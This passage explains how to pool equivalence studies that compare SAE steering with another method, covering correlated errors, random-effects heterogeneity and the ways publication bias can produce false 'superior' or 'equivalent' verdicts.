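Suppose three teams find differences of −0.004, 0.002 and 0.005, each with a standard error of 0.015. The pooled estimate is 0.001 and its standard error is 0.015/√3, or 0.0087. The 90% interval runs from −0.013 to 0.015, which is inside the margin. When the true difference is zero, three such studies have only a 49% chance of showing equivalence, while five would have an 82% chance. The teams should agree on the number of studies beforehand, because adding studies until the interval fits raises the error rate.

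The calculation is valid only if the studies estimate the same quantity, which means they must compare the same two methods, tuned with similar effort, and measure the same outcome on the same scale. Dividing each result by its own standard deviation would not make different outcomes comparable. The studies' errors must also be independent. If all three teams used the same public SAEs and this gave their errors a correlation of 0.5, the pooled standard error would be 0.0122 instead of 0.0087. The interval would then be ±0.020, slightly too wide to fit within the margin.

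The formula also assumes that the true difference is the same in every study. If the estimates were −0.04, 0 and 0.04, it would still give a pooled estimate of zero and an interval of ±0.014, although SAEs seem to help in one setting and do harm in another. A random-effects analysis allows the true difference to vary. If τ is its standard deviation between studies, the pooled standard error for k equally precise studies is

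√((SE² + τ²)/k)

For these three estimates τ is about 0.037, and the interval widens to at least ±0.038. With only three studies, τ is very uncertain, so a cautious analyst would replace the usual multiplier of 1.645 with 2.92, from the t distribution with two degrees of freedom. Even the three estimates close to zero would then have an interval of ±0.025, which is too wide to establish equivalence. More studies would help, as would publishing the score for every concept, so that others can check whether the results differ because the studies chose different concepts.

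Pooling cannot correct for missing studies. Suppose the true difference is zero, but teams publish only when SAE steering is significantly better. Their published estimates would average 0.035. Pooling three of these estimates would give an interval of 0.021 to 0.049, which lies entirely above the margin, so the verdict would be "superior".

Selection can also produce a false null. Suppose SAE steering is truly better by 0.025, but it has gone out of fashion and teams write up only estimates below 0.01. About one team in six publishes, the average published estimate is 0.002, and three papers together give an interval of −0.012 to 0.016. The verdict would be "equivalent", although the true advantage is larger than the margin. More papers selected in the same way would narrow the interval around the wrong value.
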